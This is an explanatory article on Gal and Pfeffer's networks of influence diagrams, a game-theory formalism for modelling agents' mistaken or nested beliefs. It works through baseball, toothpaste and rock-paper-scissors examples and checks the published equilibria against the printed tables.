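# Networks of Influence Diagrams: modelling what agents believe about how others decide

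## What problem were networks of influence diagrams made to solve?

A network of influence diagrams (NID) is a graph that represents a game whose players may misunderstand the game or one another. Each node, called a block, is itself a diagram of the game as someone believes it to be. The arrows between blocks show which diagram a player is thought to be using to decide, and who thinks so. Ya'akov Gal and Avi Pfeffer, computer scientists at Harvard, began publishing on NIDs in 2003. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) sets out the language in full and begins with what classical game theory takes for granted.

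Classical game theory assumes that every player knows which actions each player can take and how much each player values each outcome. The players' beliefs about the game agree and are correct. They all reason about the game in the same way, and each picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. Gal and Pfeffer had in mind settings where these assumptions are unrealistic, such as online auctions and patient-care systems, in which people deal with programs written by different organisations. A participant may follow a rule of thumb, be wrong about what the others want, or know its best move and fail to make it. A NID lets a modeller drop any of the classical assumptions and still compute what each player should do and what each will probably do.

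The language sits on top of several older tools, and a single example can carry all of them.

### A steal and a pitch-out

In Gal and Pfeffer's running example, Alice and Bob manage opposing baseball teams late in a game. Alice's team is batting and has a runner on base. She can order the runner to steal, which means running for the next base during the pitch. Bob can order a pitch-out, a throw deliberately wide of the batter that gives the catcher a better chance of getting the runner out. A pitch-out puts Bob's team at some disadvantage whether or not the runner goes. Both managers know which team is ahead, but they give their orders at the same moment, so neither sees the other's choice.

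Suppose for now that nobody is really choosing and both managers act from habit. Alice orders a steal 75% of the time when her team leads and 65% of the time when it does not. Bob orders a pitch-out 90% of the time when Alice's team leads and 50% of the time otherwise. A Bayesian network is enough to describe this. It is a directed graph without cycles in which every node is a random variable, and each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of a complete course of events is the product of the table entries:

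P(Leader, Steal, PitchOut, ThrownOut) = P(Leader) × P(Steal | Leader) × P(PitchOut | Leader) × P(ThrownOut | Steal, PitchOut)

A stealing runner is out with probability 0.8 against a pitch-out and 0.6 without one. So when Alice's team leads, a runner who goes is out with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, and since she sends the runner three times in four, the chance of an out on any given pitch is 0.585. Two more nodes, named after the managers, hold their payoffs. (There is a small oddity in the example. The story rules out a tied score, yet the table for Leader has a third value, "none", with probability 0.3. This makes no difference to how either manager should play, because both see the score before they choose.)

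### From habits to decisions

A Bayesian network can describe what Alice tends to do, but it can't be used to work out what she ought to do. Ronald Howard and James Matheson's influence diagram, published in 1984, makes this possible for a single decision-maker by adding two kinds of node. Ovals still stand for chance, while rectangles stand for decisions and diamonds for utilities, which add up to the agent's total payoff. An arrow into an oval or a diamond still means influence, but an arrow into a rectangle means that the agent sees the parent node's value before making the decision. The parents of a decision are therefore called its informational parents.

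Solving the diagram means finding a rule for each decision that picks the action with the highest expected utility given what the agent has seen. The usual method starts from the last decision and works backwards. Each decision's rectangle can then become an ordinary oval, which turns the diagram back into a Bayesian network. This conversion matters for NIDs because it lets one agent's reasoning become part of someone else's model.

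In *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2000), Brian Milch and Daphne Koller of Stanford showed how a model of one agent's decisions can change what another agent believes about the world. In their invented example, Iraq may be building a missile to carry anthrax. The United States has a vaccine that it thinks is 80% likely to work, and Iraq may have tested the vaccine and know whether it does. Solving an influence diagram for Iraq shows that buying anthrax makes sense only if Iraq has found the vaccine ineffective. An American satellite then detects a fire at the old weapons plant that the missile project would have to use. The fire makes missile work more likely, which makes an anthrax purchase more likely, which in turn makes it more likely that the vaccine is ineffective. American confidence in the vaccine therefore falls below 80%.

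Milch and Koller acknowledged their system's limits. Only one agent makes decisions, and all agents are perfect reasoners who start from the same probabilities, so they differ only in what they have observed. Milch and Koller considered giving each agent its own probability distribution, but they would then have to decide whether to model one agent's distribution over another agent's distribution, and whether to continue that hierarchy indefinitely. They called the extension "far from obvious".

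### Several players, one shared picture

A year later, in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, the same two researchers lifted the restriction to one decision-maker by giving every decision and utility node an owner (Koller and Milch, 2001). The resulting multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, describes a game. In the baseball MAID, Leader and ThrownOut are ovals, Steal is a rectangle that belongs to Alice, PitchOut is a rectangle that belongs to Bob, and each manager has a diamond. Leader is an informational parent of both decisions. No arrow runs between Steal and PitchOut, which shows that neither manager knows the other's choice when deciding.

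A strategy for a decision gives a probability distribution over actions for each combination of values of the informational parents, for instance "steal with probability p when ahead and q when behind". A strategy profile σ contains a strategy for every decision of every agent. Once σ is in place the MAID turns into a Bayesian network, which yields the expected utility of any agent a:

EU(a | σ) = Σ P(U = u | σ) × u, summed over all of a's utility nodes U and all their possible values u

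The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected utility by changing only its own strategy. Every MAID in which agents remember what they have seen and done has at least one Nash equilibrium, and some have several.

Koller and Milch developed MAIDs more to represent and solve games efficiently than to model psychology. They argued that a game tree, the usual way to write out a game move by move, can become too large. In their example, n landowners have plots along a road that is being built from north to south. Each has private information about their own plot and can see only what stands immediately to the north. The MAID for this game grows in proportion to n, whereas any tree for it grows exponentially. For some asymmetric games, though, a poorly constructed MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree. Koller and Milch also found a test for whether an agent needs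 to know the rule used at one decision in order to optimise another. A program can run this test on the graph alone, and the result may make it possible to split a large game into smaller ones that are easier to solve.

All the players in a MAID still share one diagram, which is assumed to describe the game correctly. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) explain in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that this means assuming every agent has correct prior beliefs about the world, about the other agents' beliefs, about their beliefs about others' beliefs, and so on.

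A small change to the baseball story breaks this. Gal and Pfeffer add experts who publicly advise Alice to steal and Bob to pitch out. A manager who follows the advice can blame the experts if things go wrong, so both managers are under pressure to follow it. Bob cannot tell whether Alice will follow the advice or work out her own best reply, and Alice has the same doubt about him. Her best choice depends on which she thinks he will do and, if she thinks he will work out a best reply, on what she thinks he believes about her. The original MAID cannot represent these doubts and beliefs. A modeller could add nodes until one larger MAID represented them all, and the procedure for solving a NID does build such a MAID. But as Gal and Pfeffer point out, nothing in that larger diagram marks which nodes describe the actual game and which describe someone's beliefs about it.

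### Why Bayesian games were not enough

Economists already had a standard model of players who know different things, the Bayesian game, which goes back to John Harsanyi's work of 1967. Each player has a type, which the player knows and the others may not. The type determines what the player believes about the unknown features of the payoffs and about the other players' types. If Alice alone knows whether her runner has a sore leg, she has two possible types, "sore" and "sound", and Bob has one type, which assigns a probability to each of hers. Because the other players' types also include beliefs, a list of types is enough to encode what Bob believes about what Alice believes, to any depth. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every player, whatever their type, does the best they can given their beliefs.

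Modellers usually add a further condition, the common prior. As Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, defines it, there must be one probability distribution π over payoffs and types such that

pᵢ(· | tᵢ) = π(· | tᵢ) for every player i and every type tᵢ

where pᵢ(· | tᵢ) is the belief that player i holds when of type tᵢ. In words, everybody began with the same opinion and has updated it on private information. Milch and Koller's system relied on the same condition. It is stronger than it may look. Suppose that Alice and Bob have watched the same warm-up, that she thinks the runner will probably be safe and he thinks the runner will probably be out, and that this disagreement is common knowledge between them. No common prior can produce that situation, by a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976.

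In Manea's notes, though, the common prior is an additional assumption rather than part of the definition of a Bayesian game. A Bayesian game without a common prior can already represent two managers who flatly disagree. Foxabbott and colleagues observe that most research keeps the assumption, but NIDs were not needed merely to drop it.

Gal and Pfeffer also objected that a type combines things a modeller would want to keep separate. A poker player's type has to include both the cards the player was dealt and the player's opinion of how often the opponent bluffs. A NID separates them by representing the cards as informational parents and the opinion as a block. They also objected that a Bayesian Nash equilibrium cannot directly describe a player who works out the right move and then does something else, because every type plays its best response. The solution of a NID therefore contains two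 strategies for each decision: the best response, which is what the agent should do given its beliefs, and the actually played strategy, which is what the model predicts it will do.

This second complaint seems more serious than the first, because it concerns a distinction that the standard equilibrium concept leaves out. The first is about legibility, which may not much bother someone used to types.

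### Four papers, and one claim that changed

Gal and Pfeffer developed these ideas in stages. They presented two papers in Melbourne in July 2003 at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. The conference paper, *A Language for Modeling Agents' Decision Making Processes in Games* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2003), introduced NIDs as a language for "descriptive" game theory, the study of how agents do decide rather than how they should. It covered agents with a wrong model of the world, modellers who are unsure which model an agent has, and nested beliefs about other agents' models. Its algorithm was still based on each agent being rational according to its own model. One proposed use was to calculate how much worse off an agent is for having a wrong model.

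The workshop paper *A Language for Opponent Modeling in Repeated Games* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2003) dealt with players who meet repeatedly. It added algorithms for learning the unknown probabilities in a NID, which would let a program model its opponent during play and adjust when the opponent's habits change. Gal and Pfeffer reported that this did better than playing the Nash equilibrium strategy.

At the 2004 conference, Gal and Pfeffer extended the language itself in *Reasoning about rationality and beliefs* (2004). The abstract lists three additions: agents can reason about how rational the others are, their beliefs can conflict and even be circular, and their play can depart from the game-theoretic solution. The paper also defined an equilibrium that covers both what agents believe and how they behave. The 2004 version dropped the assumption that players act on the model they have, whereas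 the 2003 algorithm had dropped the assumption that their model is right.

The 2008 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* revises and expands these three papers. It contains the worked baseball examples, a rock-paper-scissors tournament, and comparisons with rival formalisms, including games of awareness, in which players may not know that some moves exist.

In their 2004 abstract, Gal and Pfeffer state that their language is "strictly more expressive than that of Bayesian games". By 2008 they call the two "equally expressive" and claim only that NIDs can be exponentially more compact. They give no reason for the stronger claim in the 2004 abstract, and they don't mention it when they compare NIDs with Bayesian games in 2008. No published explanation of the change has been found.

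The nearest thing to a contemporary account is a student's course report, *MAIDs, NIDs and Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Cora, 2006). It says the early papers show NIDs to be a "superset" of Bayesian games, because a Bayesian game puts all uncertainty about other players into a distribution over types, whereas a NID can use an entire MAID for each possibility. This argument concerns how much structure a model displays, and it does not establish that some situation fits in a NID but not in a Bayesian game. Another possible ground, though this is a guess, is the feature that was new in 2004, play that departs from the best response, which has no counterpart in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The 2008 claim is safer to rely on because Gal and Pfeffer back it with a conversion in each direction, although the Bayesian game converted from a NID may be enormous.

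## How is a NID built and solved?

To build a NID, a modeller draws one block for each model of the game that a player might be using. The baseball game with expert advice needs three blocks. The Top-level block is the MAID of the original story, in which both managers are free to choose. Block S represents Alice as following the experts' advice. It contains only Leader and Steal, and Steal is a chance node that takes the value "steal" with probability 1 whatever the score. Block P represents Bob as always pitching out.

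Mod nodes connect the blocks. Mod[b, D] is a chance node whose values are blocks, and its probabilities are agent b's beliefs about which block the owner of decision D is using to make that decision. Bob believes there is a 70% chance that Alice will obey the experts, so Mod[Bob, Steal] assigns 0.7 to block S and 0.3 to Top-level. Mod[Alice, PitchOut] likewise assigns 0.7 to block P and 0.3 to Top-level. The owner is an automaton following a fixed strategy if D is a chance node in the chosen block, but works out a best response to the game that block describes if D is a decision node there.

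Each decision has a Mod node for every agent who decides anything in the block, including the decision's owner. Mod[Alice, Steal] therefore holds Alice's view of how she herself decides, and in this example it gives probability 1 to Top-level. (Diagrams leave out any Mod node that is certain of its own block.)

A Mod node is always a parent of its decision but never an informational parent. Its value determines which strategy is used, so it can't also be an input to that strategy. If Mod[Alice, Steal] were an informational parent, Alice's strategy would need separate instructions for when she obeys the experts and when she decides for herself.

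Gal and Pfeffer forbid one arrangement, the self-loop, in which an agent models itself in a circle. For instance, an agent may not use block L to make decision D when in block K and use block K to make the same decision when in block L, because following that chain would never lead to an action. Circles that pass through different agents are allowed. Alice may model Bob as using a block in which he models her as using the block she started from, because each of them picks a best response along the way and an equilibrium can determine those responses together.

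### From many diagrams to one

Gal and Pfeffer solve a NID by converting it into a single large MAID and solving that. Doshi, Zeng and Chen, in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, describe the process as collapsing the network from the bottom up. That description is fair when the blocks form a hierarchy, but a cycle of blocks has no bottom to start from, so the solver has to handle all the blocks in it at once.

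The conversion has six steps:

1. Copy the nodes of each block. A chance or utility node that comes after a decision, such as ThrownOut, gets one copy per agent, because agents who expect different actions also expect different consequences. A node that doesn't depend on any decision, such as Leader, gets one copy per block.
2. Connect the copies as the originals were connected, keeping each agent's copies together, and give them the original probability tables.
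3. For each decision D, add a decision node BR[D] for the owner's best response. Its informational parents are the owner's copies of whatever the owner could see in the original block.
4. For each decision and each agent a, add a chance node D_a, which holds what a believes about the action taken at D. Its parents are Mod[a, D] and one other node. For the owner of the decision this other node is BR[D], and for anyone else it is the owner's belief node.
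5. Link the blocks. If agent b in block K gives some probability to block L for decision D, draw an arrow from the owner's node for D in L to b's belief node for D in K.
6. Make every belief node a multiplexer, a switch that copies one parent and ignores the others. The value of the Mod node sets the switch. If the value is another block, the belief node copies the owner's action there. If it is the present block, the owner's node copies BR[D] and everyone else's node copies the owner's.

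In the baseball game, Bob's belief node for Steal copies the automaton's "steal" from block S with probability 0.7 and Alice's best response in Top-level with probability 0.3. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) describes the same kind of switch in a related formalism. There, a model node selects which candidate model of the other agent supplies the distribution over that agent's actions.

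Gal and Pfeffer's upper bound on the size of the converted MAID is the size of one block times the number of blocks times the number of agents. For the baseball NID, the converted MAID has 21 nodes, compared with six in the original MAID. They call the converted MAID "complicated and hard to understand", which is part of their case for working with the NID instead.

They also prove that the conversion never introduces a cycle, which a MAID cannot contain. Within a block, every arrow runs forward in the order of play. An arrow between blocks joins two nodes for the same decision, and a chain of such arrows could return to its start only if there were a self-loop. But the proof assumes that every block puts the decisions in the same order. Suppose that in Alice's block she sees Bob's action before choosing her own, that in Bob's block he sees hers first, and that Alice thinks Bob is using his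 block while Bob thinks Alice is using hers. Alice's action then depends on Bob's and his depends on hers, so the six steps produce a cycle, although neither agent is modelling themselves. The theorem therefore also needs the condition that all blocks share the same order of moves, which the examples in the 2008 article all meet.

No step links the copies of Leader, so the score in block S is a separate random draw from the score in Top-level. This doesn't affect Bob's forecast here, because an obedient Alice steals at any score. If her behaviour in block S depended on the score, a modeller would have to link the copies for Bob's forecast to reflect the score he sees.

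### Two strategies for each decision

Let σ be a Nash equilibrium of the converted MAID, and let pa stand for what the owner of decision D has seen. For agent a, who owns D in block K, the two strategies are:

Best response: θ(D | pa) = σ(BR[D] | pa)

Actually played: φ(D | pa) = P^σ(D_a | pa)

Here P^σ is the probability distribution that results once every agent follows σ. The best response comes straight from the equilibrium. The actually played strategy comes from the other side of the switch, so it mixes the best response in K with whatever the agent does in the other blocks it may be using. If L is the only other block, and the agent's strategy there doesn't depend on what it has seen, then

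φ_K(D | pa) = P(Mod[a, D] = K | pa) × θ_K(D | pa) + P(Mod[a, D] = L | pa) × φ_L(D)

The two strategies are the same when the agent is certain of using block K. Each best response also depends on what the other agents will actually play, so the solver has to find all the strategies together. If the converted MAID has several equilibria, the NID may have several as well. Doshi and colleagues object to relying on Nash equilibrium because it may leave an agent with several joint solutions and no clear way to choose between them.

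### The baseball game with expert advice

Gal and Pfeffer print a payoff for Alice for each course of events, and Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers. If her team leads and her runner goes against a pitch-out, she gets −60 when he is out and 110 when he is safe. He is out with probability 0.8, so stealing is worth 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 110 = −26 to her. The same sum for the other cases gives her expected payoffs:

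| Score | Alice's order | Bob pitches out | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice leads | Steal | −26 | −4 |
| Alice leads | Stay | 10 | 0 |
| Bob leads | Steal | −50 | −16 |
| Bob leads | Stay | 20 | 0 |

Staying is better for Alice in every column, whoever leads. If both managers know this and know that the other is rational, Bob expects her to stay. A pitch-out would then lower his payoff by 10 or 20, so he doesn't call one. The plain MAID has one equilibrium, in which nobody steals or pitches out.

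The experts change Bob's decision. He thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Alice will obey them and steal. Otherwise, he expects her to choose her best response, which is to stay. When Alice leads, a pitch-out is worth 0.7 × 26 − 0.3 × 10 = 15.2 to him, and holding back is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. When his own team leads, the values are 29 and 11.2. Bob therefore pitches out at either score. He would do the same if he thought Alice was much less likely to obey, since the break-even probability is about 0.31 when she leads and 0.37 when he does.

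Alice still stays, because stealing isn't worthwhile whatever Bob does. She also correctly predicts that he will pitch out. She assigns probability 0.7 to his doing so on the experts' advice, and in the remaining 0.3 pitching out is his best response anyway. The Top-level block represents reality in this example, and both managers are certain to play their best responses there, so these are the strategies they actually play. Bob expects to gain 15.2 or 29 but loses 10 or 20, because his reasoning, though correct, starts from a wrong belief about Alice.

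### The printed equilibria do not follow from the printed tables

These results differ from those Gal and Pfeffer report. Each cell below gives the probability of a steal, then the probability of a pitch-out.

| Model | Score | Printed equilibrium | Equilibrium from the printed tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAID | Alice leads | 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| Plain MAID | Bob leads | 0.8, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| NID | Alice leads | 0.56, 0.47 | 0, 1 |
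| NID | Bob leads | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The error appears in both the preprint and the version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which have the same tables and equilibria. The journal's page for Gal and Pfeffer's article showed no correction in July 2026.

No equilibrium of these tables can have Alice stealing, even occasionally, because an agent never plays a strictly worse action in equilibrium. Rounding or a choice among several equilibria therefore can't explain the mismatch. Gal and Pfeffer also put the probability that a stealing runner is thrown out in the MAID's equilibrium at 0.57, but their own table makes it at least 0.6 whatever Bob does. They say the expert advice makes Alice "considerably less likely" to steal, which fits their figures only as an average over the two scores, because her printed rate rises from 0.2 to 0.56 when she is leading.

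Changing one table entry would explain part of the gap. If a runner were out with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6 when Bob doesn't pitch out, stealing would be worth 15 to Alice in that case when she is leading. In the plain MAID, she would then steal with probability 10/51 and Bob would pitch out with probability 15/51, which round to the printed 0.2 and 0.3. But when Bob is leading, the same change gives about 0.27 and 0.07, far from the printed 0.8 and 0.5. It also leaves the NID's solution unchanged, with Alice staying and Bob pitching out. Perhaps Gal and Pfeffer solved the game with an earlier set of tables, but this is a guess.

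The definitions and the conversion don't depend on these numbers, but the printed equilibria are unsuitable for testing a program that solves NIDs.

### Agents who may not follow their own advice

In the baseball game each manager doubts only the other, but self-modelling lets a NID represent an agent who doubts itself. Suppose there are two pitches, and Bob thinks there is a 0.3 probability that he will give in to social pressure on the second and pitch out whatever his best response is. The usual way to plan the first pitch, working backwards from the best response on the second, assumes that Bob will play that response. In the NID, Mod[Bob, PitchOut₂] instead assigns probability 0.7 to Top-level and 0.3 to a block in which he always pitches out. If his best response is to pitch out with probability q, he will actually do so with probability 0.7q + 0.3.

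The published numbers for this example are inconsistent with that formula, whatever the payoffs are. Gal and Pfeffer report best responses of 0.2 when Alice leads and 0.52 when Bob leads. The formula then gives actual rates of 0.44 and about 0.66, but Gal and Pfeffer report 0.58 and 0.71.

The other example of self-modelling has only one agent, a toothpaste company that decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. Sales will be high with probability 0.5 without advertising and 0.7 with it. The executives know that once they have advertised, they will become overconfident and put the probability at 0.9. A second block, Bias, contains this inflated estimate. The Mod node for the production decision has Advertise as a parent and gives probability 1 to Bias if the company advertises and 0 if it does not. The company thus has some control over whether it will be biased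 later.

Given the printed profits, the company should advertise whether or not it has the bias. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that only an unbiased company should, because advertising would lead the biased one to increase production when it shouldn't. But a company that advertises and increases production makes 70 if sales are high and loses 70 if they are low. At the true odds, its expected profit is 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 70 = 28, compared with 23 if it advertises without increasing production. The increase is therefore the right decision, and the bias does no harm.

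A larger loss restores the intended result. The table shows expected profits with the printed loss of 70 and with a loss of 115.

| Situation | Increase (loss of 70) | Increase (loss of 115) | No increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises, true odds of 0.7 | 28 | 14.5 | 23 |
| Advertises, inflated odds of 0.9 | 56 | 51.5 | 41 |
| Does not advertise, odds of 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

With the larger loss, a company that has advertised relies on its inflated odds and expects 51.5 from increasing production and 41 from leaving it alone. It therefore increases production, which is really worth 14.5. Without advertising, it would see the odds correctly, leave production alone and make 15, so it does slightly better not to advertise. An unbiased company would advertise, leave production alone and make 23. A loss of 115 is only one possible repair, since any loss between about 114 and 219 has the same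 effect. A smaller loss makes advertising worthwhile despite the bias, and a larger one deters even the overconfident company from increasing production.

The example also shows a gap in the definition of a best response. After advertising, the Mod node is certain to select Bias, so the switch never copies BR[Increase] from the Top-level block, and the company's choice there doesn't affect profit. Any choice at that node is therefore consistent with equilibrium, although Gal and Pfeffer say that the best response is not to increase production and that the equilibrium is unique. To get the intended answer, a modeller has to leave a small probability that Mod does not select Bias after advertising. With the repaired payoffs, this probability must stay below about 6%, or advertising becomes the better choice again.

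## What can NIDs express, and how well did they work?

It is more common for two people to disagree about the facts than for an agent to distrust its own future choices. Gal and Pfeffer represent such a disagreement by adding one variable, the runner's speed, to the baseball game. A fast runner who steals is out with probability 0.4 against a pitch-out and 0.2 without one. For a slow runner the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, as in the original game. Bob is sure the runner is slow, but he thinks there is a 0.8 probability that Alice believes the runner is fast and a 0.2 probability that she agrees with him.

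The NID has two blocks that describe the same game and differ only in the table for Speed. Speed is "slow" with probability 1 in Top-level, which here represents Bob's view, and "fast" with probability 1 in block L. Mod[Bob, Steal] connects the blocks, with probability 0.8 on L and 0.2 on Top-level.

No common prior can produce these beliefs. Bob thinks it likely that the runner is slow and that Alice is nevertheless certain the runner is fast, so a common prior would have to give that case some probability. But if Alice updated the same prior, she would have to allow for a slow runner, which contradicts her certainty. A NID can represent these beliefs because each block has its own tables, which don't have to match.

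If the runner is fast and Alice's team is ahead, stealing is worth 42 to Alice against a pitch-out and 72 without one, while staying is worth 10 and 0. If Bob's team is ahead, stealing is worth 30 and 68, and staying 20 and 0. Alice therefore always steals in block L. As before, she always stays if she knows that the runner is slow. When Alice's team leads, a pitch-out is therefore worth 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 to Bob, and not pitching out is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. When Bob's team leads, a pitch-out is worth 36 to him and not pitching out is worth 12.8.

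Bob should therefore pitch out, but Gal and Pfeffer report that he doesn't. They explain that a slow runner will probably be out anyway. That is true, but by their own tables a pitch-out raises Bob's gain from 4 to 26 if Alice steals, which easily outweighs the risk of wasting it. He would in fact waste it, because Alice's own Mod node puts her in Top-level, where she knows that the runner is slow. She therefore stays, and Bob loses 10 or 20.

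Economists already had a way to remove such disagreements. Gal and Pfeffer cite a result in Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook that a modeller can make any finite game with inconsistent beliefs consistent by changing the payoffs. In the baseball case, everyone could start with even odds on the two possible Alices if Bob's payoffs were multiplied by 1.6 when he faces the one who believes the runner is fast and by 0.4 when he faces the other. A pitch-out is then worth 0.5 × 1.6 × 26 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 10, which is 18.8 again. Bob behaves as he did before, but the rewritten game strangely represents his mistake about Alice's beliefs as caring four times as much about one Alice as about the other.

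Mod nodes are chance nodes, so they can also represent a suspicion that two other people are working together. In the voting example, Alice, Bob and Carol elect one of themselves to chair a committee, and Alice, the incumbent, keeps the post if there is a tie. The node Collude gives probability 0.2 to no pact between Bob and Carol, 0.3 to a pact to elect Bob and 0.5 to a pact to elect Carol. It is a parent of both Mod[Alice, B] and Mod[Alice, C], which represent Alice's beliefs about how Bob and Carol will vote, so the two beliefs are correlated. Under each pact, the partner who is meant to support the other still votes for himself or herself with probability 0.1. Alice gets some credit for backing the winner and does best to vote for Carol. In the printed equilibrium, Carol then votes for Bob half the time, which can't be right, because with Alice's vote she wins by voting for herself.

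### Beliefs that run in a circle

Suppose now that Bob thinks Alice is using block L, and that the Alice of block L thinks Bob is using Top-level. The arrows between the blocks form a loop, so these two blocks are enough to represent what Bob believes, what he believes Alice believes, what he believes she believes about his beliefs, and so on without end.

The printed example of such a loop has several faults. Both of its Mod tables select Top-level with probability 1, so no arrow leads from Top-level to block L, and the loop described in the text is missing. In the reported equilibrium, nobody steals or pitches out in either block. But with the loop as described and the payoffs as printed, Alice in block L steals whatever she expects Bob to do, and Bob, who expects this, pitches out. Since her choice doesn't depend on his, the loop has no effect on the answer.

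When the managers disagree less about the runner, a loop can lead both to randomize. Suppose both believe that a stealing runner is out with probability 0.8 against a pitch-out. Without a pitch-out, Bob thinks the probability is 0.6, and Alice, as modelled in block L, thinks it is 0.5. When her team leads, Alice prefers to stay if she expects a pitch-out, and Bob prefers not to pitch out if he expects her to stay. But she prefers to steal if she expects no pitch-out, and he prefers to pitch out if he expects a steal. In the only equilibrium, she steals with probability 10/32 (about 0.31) and he pitches out with probability 15/51 (about 0.29). Neither can then gain by changing strategy, given their own beliefs about the runner.

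### Does equal power mean nothing new?

NIDs also need loops to represent every Bayesian game, because players in these games can have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on without end.

Gal and Pfeffer prove that NIDs can, by giving every type its own block. Take the game in which only Alice knows whether her runner has a sore leg. It needs three blocks, one for Alice with a sore runner, one for Alice with a sound runner and one for Bob:

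1. Bob's block contains a chance node with his probabilities for the two types of Alice.
2. That node is a parent of Mod[Bob, Steal], which selects the block of whichever type the node picks.
3. In both of Alice's blocks, Mod[Alice, PitchOut] selects Bob's block.
4. Each block takes its own player's payoffs from the Bayesian game. The other player gets a dummy payoff there, 1 for one arbitrary action and 0 for the rest. This has no effect on the block's own player, who predicts the other's action from the other's block.
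5. Each player is certain of using their own block, and so plays the best response.

The equilibria of the two games correspond, and the NID grows only in proportion to the size of the Bayesian game.

To go in the opposite direction, from a NID to a Bayesian game, Gal and Pfeffer convert the NID to a MAID, write the MAID out as a game tree, and then list every complete plan that each player could follow. The result is a Bayesian game in which each player has one type, and it may be enormous. A player who sees five yes-or-no facts before making a yes-or-no decision may face 32 different situations and so has 2³² possible plans, more than four billion. This is a brute-force method, and Gal and Pfeffer accept that a more compact one may exist. The converted game also does not separately represent what an agent actually plays, because self-modelling has become part of the game's chance moves.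 Recovering that information requires the original NID.

Every NID can be converted into a Bayesian game, but Gal and Pfeffer argue that NIDs are more compact and easier to read.

A NID can be more compact than a Bayesian game written out in full. With ten players who each have two types and two actions, a full payoff table has 2²⁰ entries per player, which is more than a million. A NID can replace it with several small tables if each part of the payoff depends on only a few actions. But *Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) introduced a graphical form that can represent any Bayesian game and is compact for many common kinds of structure, such as symmetry between players or independent types. A modeller can therefore get much of the saving from a graph without blocks.

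The readability argument is that a type can hide why a player wants something. In the Bayesian game that Gal and Pfeffer have in mind, the runner's speed appears only through its effect on the payoffs. Stealing against a pitch-out is worth 42 to an Alice who believes the runner is fast, but it would also be worth 42 to an Alice who knew the runner was slow and valued a safe steal at 450 instead of 110. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to influence her, because learning the truth about the runner would change only the first Alice's mind. The NID shows this difference, since the first Alice has an unusual table for Speed and the second has an unusual table for payoffs.

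This is a good reason to prefer a NID to a bare table of types. It is a weaker reason to prefer one to the fuller definition in Manea's lecture notes, which would let the runner's speed remain a separate variable. Gal and Pfeffer offer no evidence from people who have tried to use both languages. A NID's separate strategy for what an agent actually plays is harder to find in either version of a Bayesian game, and seems the better answer to the sceptic.

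### The rock-paper-scissors test

Gal and Pfeffer tested a NID on repeated rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. To do better, a program has to find a pattern in its opponent's moves, while the opponent may be looking for patterns in the program's own.

The test used programs from the first international competition for this game. Darse Billings organised the competition in September 1999, according to *Roshambo*, a reference page from the International Computer Games Association. Programs that used the equilibrium strategy finished in the middle. Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won with a strategy that accounted for the possibility that its opponent was predicting its moves, or predicting its predictions. Gal and Pfeffer built their NID on the same idea.

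Bob is the NID player and Alice is his opponent. A predictor uses the past moves to estimate what comes next. Suppose it gives rock as Alice's next move. The blocks then work as follows:

| Block | What the player assumes | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Alice follows the predictor | Rock |
| B1 | Bob thinks Alice is using Automaton | Paper |
| A1 | Alice thinks Bob is using B1 | Scissors |
| B2 | Bob thinks Alice is using A1 | Rock |
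| A2 | Alice thinks Bob is using B2 | Paper |

Alice plays rock in one of her three blocks, scissors in another and paper in the third. Because the game has only three moves, another level of second-guessing would repeat one of them, so Bob needs only these three models of her.

In the Top-level block, Bob gives each model a probability and plays the best response to the mixture. If he gives 0.5 to Automaton, 0.2 to A1 and 0.3 to A2, paper beats Automaton and loses to A1, for an expected score of 0.3. Rock scores −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so he plays paper.

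Bob has to learn these probabilities, and those of the predictor, during the match. The NID player starts with random values and updates them after every round with an online form of expectation-maximisation. This method estimates which unseen causes, here Alice's possible blocks, probably produced the observed moves, then adjusts the probabilities to fit. Because the updating continues throughout the match, Bob can respond when Alice changes her approach.

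The NID player played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the ten best entrants of the 1999 competition and won every match. Its largest wins were against programs that made a single definite prediction from past moves and didn't account for the possibility that the opponent might be modelling them. It also beat the programs that tried to double- or triple-guess their opponents.

The conditions make this less impressive than it sounds. Iocaine Powder normally returned to the equilibrium strategy when it was losing, which would have limited its losses. Gal and Pfeffer switched this off to see whether the NID player could learn how Iocaine Powder reasoned. That was a reasonable aim, but it means the NID player never faced the program that won in 1999. They also restricted every rival to the last 100 rounds. The NID player had less information, since it used only the last four, but it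 was designed to work that way, while its rivals were not designed for a 100-round limit. The rivals were also old by the time of the 2008 article, and Iocaine Powder had finished only third in the second competition, in July 2000.

The lack of a comparison between the NID player and a simpler program seems more important than any of these. For a given prediction, the three models of Alice produce the predicted move and the two others, so a short program could learn three probabilities and choose the best reply without any influence diagrams. Gal and Pfeffer's stated purpose was to show that reasoning about mental models "can make a difference". The result supports that, but it is much weaker evidence that a programmer needs a NID for such reasoning.

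Gal and Pfeffer also mention models "inspired by NIDs" that learned how people play negotiation games. They cite two papers, from 2004 and 2006, on learning people's social preferences and predicting their bids. They don't describe either paper as using a full NID, so rock-paper-scissors is the only competitive test in the 2008 article.

### Other ways to model a mistaken player

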